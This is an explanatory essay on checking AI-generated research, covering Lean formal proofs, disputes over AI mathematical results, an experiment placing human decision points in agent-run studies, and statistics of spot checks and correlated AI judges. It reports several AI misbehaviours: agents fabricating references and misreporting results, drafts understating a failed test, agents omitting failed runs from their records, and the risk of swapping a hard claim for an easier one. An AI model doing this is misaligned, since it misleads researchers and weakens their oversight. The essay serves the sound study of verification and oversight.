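The easiest thing to check is whether a proof contains extra assumptions. In Lean, an author can use the keyword "sorry" to leave a step unproved, or add new axioms. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of famous problems, accepts a solution only if it has no "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A single command lists the axioms a proof depends on.

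That command won't reveal an assumption written into the theorem itself. If a theorem begins "suppose *n* is both odd and even", any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept the proof. Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one assumption at a time and running the check again. If the proof still passes without an assumption that should be essential, the translation is probably wrong.

Someone also has to check the formal statement against the original, which can be difficult even before anyone attempts a proof. Reservoir's collection marks its statements of two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, as incomplete and not valid targets.

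AI systems do not yet make this comparison reliably. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checks on meaning. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon found serious faults. For one book, Meta's paper claimed that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements, but a user who looked through them couldn't find one without a fatal error. These comments were about individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26.

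Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always decide whether a text has a faithful translation. This is because a definition like that of *n* may have a value only if some equation has no solution, and no general method can settle every such question. Eigner and colleagues conclude that a person must stay involved. A person can say which meaning was intended, but people have no general method for those equations either. Bastounis and colleagues' proof covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular theorem is hard to translate.

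Finally, Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result is new or important, or whether the proof credits its sources. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing solutions that the person who maintains a list of these problems didn't know about. After OpenAI published ten more results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

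### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known test of formal checking is the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents working simultaneously found the proof. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

The result is that a smooth fluid, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them would settle it. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, the two in which the equations break down. In *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's public collection of Lean files, the description of the formal theorems matches those versions. The result doesn't show whether the equations can break down without an outside force.

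Mathematicians generally believe the proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the 166-page written version with the Lean files and found differences. In one place, the written version bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because it needs more information to reach the same conclusion. Elsewhere, the Lean files prove a different bound on the pressure by a different argument.

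These differences don't cast doubt on the final theorem, which Lean accepted. Bastounis and colleagues say that nobody should treat the written proof as checked, so a mathematician who wants to use the stronger bound still has to verify it by hand. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, considers a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it, according to the website The Dreamers. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

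### The dispute over the proof

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year. They kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI had sent its first prompt after hearing about their work. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training.

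OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and that it later connected the rumour with the two mathematicians. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the mathematicians' work before its release, and points out that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. But it wrote that it thought it unlikely, though it "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. It recognises that they were first to solve a related problem, on fluids without viscosity but with an outside force.

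Lean can't settle this dispute, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. Someone independent would need to examine the company's training data and the agents' records.

Mathematicians also disagree with OpenAI about what such a proof is for. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote in a statement published on 11 September that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage the field. OpenAI said its goals were to report how fast its models were improving and to help scientists advance research.

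James Maynard of Oxford, who signed the statement, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from this proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, agreed that the paper teaches little as it stands, but thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results were formalized in Lean. OpenAI wrote that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

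On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, leaving 719. It revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the original collection, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody had checked all the others. Lean would catch a sign error that breaks a proof if someone translated the faulty argument faithfully.

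The best-known claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had confirmed none of the best-known claims when the papers were released, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent confirmation of any of them. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about how to release the papers stressed that its involvement did not validate the results.

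Many of the objections concern whether people can use the papers at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the output described it as "a serious hallucination". That is a reason to look at the paper closely, but an AI's assessment of a proof is much weaker evidence than a Lean check or a specific error.

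Andrew Sutherland of MIT raised a different doubt, about OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes him as saying that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the work. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its advisers had recommended disclosing such details. A theorem can be true even if the account of its discovery is wrong, so Sutherland's objection is about what the model can do, not whether the mathematics is correct.

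### When proofs arrive faster than people can read them

The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results had no Lean version. If an expert needs two 40-hour weeks to check each one, checking them all would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Many people can share the checking, but only a few specialists may be able to judge any one paper.

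Formal proofs reduce this work considerably. When a result has a Lean proof, the expert can read the formal statement and its definitions and leave the proof itself to be checked by Lean's kernel. The reading might take hours instead of weeks, although some definitions are long.

But someone has to produce the formal version, which can be far longer than the original. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem was 18 pages long, and its Lean version was 1.2 million lines. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that the written proof could cite a deep earlier theorem, whereas the Lean version had to include a full proof of it. A computer can check a proof that long, but people are unlikely to read it to learn why the theorem is true.

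OpenAI has promised more formal proofs, clearer writing in future releases and money for workshops where mathematicians can study the results. It also told its advisory group that the group would not advise on how fast the company pursues new mathematics. OpenAI therefore decides how quickly new proofs arrive, while mathematicians outside the company have to do much of the work of understanding them.

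## Arranging a research workflow so that checks catch errors

Outside mathematicians could check OpenAI's manuscripts only after the company had released them. In an ordinary research project, a person can check the work at several stages and stop it before publication. An early check can save a lot of effort, because if the data can't answer the question, all the later work is useless.

### An experiment with three decision points

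In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether arranging a project differently changes how often it fails. AI agents carried out 200 social science projects, from choosing a question to drafting the paper, using four datasets. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In half of the projects, the model wrote the code for preparing the data and estimating the results, and the work moved automatically from each stage to the next. In the other half, fixed code did both jobs, and a person made three decisions:

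1. which question to study, before seeing any estimates
2. whether the identification strategy was sound, before seeing the final estimates (this is the reasoning that lets a study separate cause from mere correlation)
3. whether the paper was fit to publish.

Three experts then judged each project.

| | Unconstrained | Fixed code and human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 37% | 83% |
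| The identification strategy was credible | 31% | 65% |
| The text matched the results | 29% | 78% |
| Critical failure | 72% | 16% |

In one project, agents tried to estimate the effect of a rural health insurance scheme in China on inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after it began. This comparison works only if the two groups were changing in parallel beforehand, and a standard test showed that they weren't. The early drafts understated this problem. AI reviewers in later rounds treated it as a reason not to publish, and the person with the power to stop the work refused to approve the paper.

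### What the 16% leaves out

Of the 100 projects with human decisions, 35 lacked a credible identification strategy, but only 16 counted as critical failures. Zhu and colleagues didn't count a project as a failure if the person withheld its paper, so at least 19 projects had this fault but weren't counted. They don't report how many papers were withheld.

The rule makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers out of journals. But a workflow that withheld every paper would have a failure rate of zero, so the 16% doesn't measure how often this one produces a good paper. In the unconstrained half, 28 of 100 projects met all three criteria. In the other half, the number could be anywhere from 26 to 65, based on the published figures, depending on how often the same project failed more than one criterion. Failures overlapped almost completely in the unconstrained half, so the number in the other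 half is probably closer to 65.

The experts were not supposed to know which arrangement had produced a project, but a record that ends with a person refusing to publish reveals the arrangement.

Many of the remaining identification failures arose because the data could not support the causal claim. A person can reject such a study or choose another question, but checking cannot make the data suitable.

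### Fixed code or human decisions?

The main experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show which one helped. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran another 80 projects on two of the datasets, 20 for each combination. The table shows how many failed.

| | Human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fixed code and human decisions both contribute. The evidence is stronger for fixed code. Eleven of 40 projects failed with it, compared with 23 of 40 without it (p about 0.01). Thirteen of 40 failed with human decisions, compared with 21 of 40 without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p about 0.11). If withheld papers didn't count as failures here either, that difference also overstates how much the decisions improved the research itself.

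It isn't clear how the fixed code helped. Data processing was the main fault in only one failed project in each half of the main experiment, even though the model had written the code in one half. The halves differed more in invented references and other fabrications (21 projects against three) and in text that misreported the results (18 against three).

The paper also leaves unclear who made the decisions. It refers to a "human PI" (principal investigator) but doesn't say who this was, whether more than one person took the role, or how long they spent. It also mentions "gate-specific approval agents", so software may have done some of the work at the decision points. If the system's designers made the decisions, other researchers might not do as well.

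The failure rate fell most, from 88% to 16%, on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, a dataset that hardly appears in the medical literature. On a well-known survey of older Chinese adults, it fell from 64% to 20%. Oversight may help most where the model has the least prior information, but with 25 projects per dataset in each half, the difference between the datasets could be due to chance.

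### How much effort to spend at a decision point

Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for dividing a person's effort between a decision point and general oversight of the project:

share of effort at the decision point = (1/*a*) × log(*c* × *n* × *a* / *z*)

- *n* is the number of candidate outputs, such as possible research questions.
- *c* measures how similar the candidates are in quality. The model assumes that a higher *c* also makes each candidate more of a burden to deal with.
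- *a* is how productive effort is at the decision point.
- *z* is how productive effort is in general oversight.

The formula comes from assuming that general oversight improves the work at a constant rate, while effort at the decision point brings smaller and smaller gains. At the best share, a little more effort would help equally in either place.

If *n* is 5, *c* is 2, and *a* and *z* are both 4, the share is log(10)/4, or about 58%. With only one candidate (*n* = 1), it drops to about 17%. If *z* were 40, the share would be zero, and the best arrangement would have no decision point at that stage.

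The formula is a theoretical model, and the numbers in the example are invented. The experiment neither varied nor recorded how much effort people spent. The formula illustrates why choosing among many candidates might deserve more attention, but a researcher couldn't use it to decide how to divide their time.

### Spot checks

A person at a decision point can't usually read everything, so they may check a random sample. If a share *q* of the items are wrong and the checker notices a share *s* of the errors, then with *k* checks

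chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *qs*)^*k*

If 2% of items are wrong and the checker notices half of the errors, each check has a 1% chance of finding one. The chance of finding at least one in 100 checks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same checker would have these chances with other error rates:

| Items that are wrong | Chance that 100 checks find at least one error |
|---|---|
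| 0.2% | 10% |
| 2% | 63% |
| 6% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% |

*Counting the Bandages* gives an upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, when *k* checks find no errors. If the checker misses nothing, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or about 3% after 100 checks. Finding no errors in 100 checks is therefore good evidence against an error rate of 10%, but weak evidence against one of 2%. If the checker misses half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 6%, so nearly 600 entries in a table of 10,000 could still be wrong.

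To show that fewer than 1% of entries are wrong, a perfect checker would need to check about 300 entries without finding an error, and a checker that catches half of all errors would need about 600. Researchers can estimate the share of errors a checker misses by planting some and counting how many it catches. They should also sample each important group separately.

If a checker who notices half of all errors finds one in 100 entries, that suggests about 200 of the 10,000 entries are wrong, so correcting the one entry isn't enough. The researcher should decide beforehand how many errors will stop the project for a full recheck, because errors are easy to explain away once the results look good.

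### When checkers make the same mistakes

A second checker helps less if both people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each misses half of the errors. If their misses are independent, 25% of errors will get past both checkers, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.4, 35% will.

AI checkers often share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. For *n* checkers whose errors have an average correlation *r*,

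effective number of independent checkers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

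Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem of correlated errors, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. People's errors were also correlated, but less so, with ten people equivalent to about four to six independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten models with openly available weights. The correlation was 0.206, so together they are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Both studies used short judgments, and the correlation may differ when models review code or whole papers.

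Checkers are more likely to make different mistakes if they work in different ways. For example, one could read the original code while another writes new code from the description of the method, without either seeing the other's conclusions.

### Deciding before the results are known

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the person chose the question and approved the identification strategy before seeing the final estimates, so an attractive result couldn't influence either decision. The experiment didn't test the effect of this timing separately, which would require a group that made the same decisions after seeing the estimates.

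People can also judge a random sample of items before seeing the AI's answers, then use those judgments to correct the estimate. This is a stronger safeguard than prompting them to reconsider an answer they have already read.

A written plan protects the analysis in a similar way. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that a plan is needed more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because it is easier to try many versions and report the best one. This answers the objection that registering a plan for such an experiment is pointless. The paper accepts that researchers can explore first, register afterwards and lie about it, but argues that a dated plan makes lying riskier, especially if they also share their raw outputs and code. That seems right only if the shared outputs include the early runs.

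*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an earlier paper on the same research system, describes a log of every question the AI proposes, including those the researcher rejects. In one project, the AI proposed eight questions about rural women in China. If a researcher tested all eight at the 0.05 level and none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 34%, assuming independent tests. A reader who sees the log can ask for a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Zhu and Wang warn that their system doesn't itself solve this multiple-testing problem.

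### Records that make checking quicker

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that reviewers should be able to verify an agent's claim with far less effort than it took to produce, and without rerunning the experiment. It describes evaluators who spent hours going through one agent's code and logs to find out what the agent had actually optimised, which took nearly as much work as the original research.

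*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) says a research record should connect each claim with its evidence and the earlier files that led to it, and show who or what accepted or rejected it. A long log isn't enough without this information. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, says checkers should use the raw data instead of a model's description of it, because models tend to mistake errors for meaningful results.

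*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that even a detailed provenance record doesn't guarantee that the recorded steps are the ones that ran. Agents that choose what to record can leave out a failed run, so it is safer for separate software to write the record, as Mo proposed.

To test whether a record helps a checker, researchers can plant errors and change only the record. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes such a test on 50 claims from each of three research systems. The same kind of AI auditor examined each system's claims using that system's own records. When auditors used the records of a simple coding agent, they identified inflated scores for rare categories in only seven of nine cases. The test used AI auditors, so it doesn't show how much time the records would save a person.

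### An audit with four human decisions

The framework that Eigner and colleagues proposed in November 2026 combines several of these ideas. Software and AI agents do most of the checking, and a person makes four decisions:

1. Before the checks, the person states the exact claims and what would count as success.
2. After the checks, the person reviews how the software interpreted anything ambiguous.
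3. After an audit compares each check with the original claim, the person decides what to do about any mismatch. They can order another attempt, accept the mismatch with a label, openly change the claim or stop.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms a record of what the person and the AI each contributed.

The list of claims is fixed before any check begins, so an AI can't replace a difficult claim with an easier one without anyone noticing. A serious mismatch, such as a changed claim, stops the audit until the person decides how to proceed.

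Eigner and colleagues tried the checking stage on the claim that the largest value of *xe*^(−*x*), for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is a rounded value. The software tested both the exact and the rounded reading. Two programs refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while a third couldn't decide either one. Whoever made the claim still had to say which reading they intended.

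The example covered only two claims and didn't include the later audit. Eigner and colleagues haven't measured how many errors their framework finds or how much time it takes. They also acknowledge that one AI wrote the instructions for all three programs, so it could have misread a claim in the same way each time.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A project in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues took about 20 to 25 minutes and cost roughly a dollar. At that speed, one computer could finish about 20 projects in an eight-hour day, but if the three human decisions took an hour in total per project, one person could handle only eight. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses the term *verification debt* for checking that researchers put off. According to the paper, better models can help with the checking but may also produce more connected material to check, or take researchers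 into fields they know less well.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

*Counting the Bandages* compares two imaginary analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skips the check and finishes in six minutes, with both errors still in the brief. Skipping the check saves 28 minutes, so it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 14 minutes to deal with later. Dealing with a wrong figure in a published paper would usually take far longer.

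Checking can greatly reduce the time AI saves. According to the same paper, OpenAI announced that AI models could do a set of professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts. But when an expert reviewed the output and redid what failed, GPT-5, now an old model, made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast.

The paper also models when checking is worthwhile. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error wastes 600. Checking then saves time only if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below this, someone would need to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

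In this model, a worker who knows the error rate should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong and about four minutes if 2% are. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the worker checks for less time when the AI is better. A researcher could lower that share by making errors easier to find. If finding one took half as long, the share would fall to about 0.42%. These are predictions about an ideal worker, and nobody has tested them on people.

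### Checks that don't need a person

Some checks follow an exact rule, such as that a number in the text must match the one in a table. A program can apply such a rule to every item, while a person usually has time to check only a sample.

Suppose a report contains 10,000 numbers and 200 are wrong. A person who spot-checks 100 and notices half of the errors among them would find one on average. A program that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct numbers would flag 258 numbers, 160 of them wrong. If a person judged those 258 correctly, 40 errors would remain.

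Some of these checks can run without a person. Eigner and colleagues recommend letting an AI search for an answer and having a small, well-tested program verify it, as Lean does with proofs. Having a person repeat the check would take more time and probably add very little accuracy.

A person still has to make the judgments that no exact rule covers, such as whether the data can answer the question or whether the program tested the intended claim. Someone should also occasionally plant an error to see whether the automated checks catch it, because a checking program that has stopped working may report no errors even when there are some.
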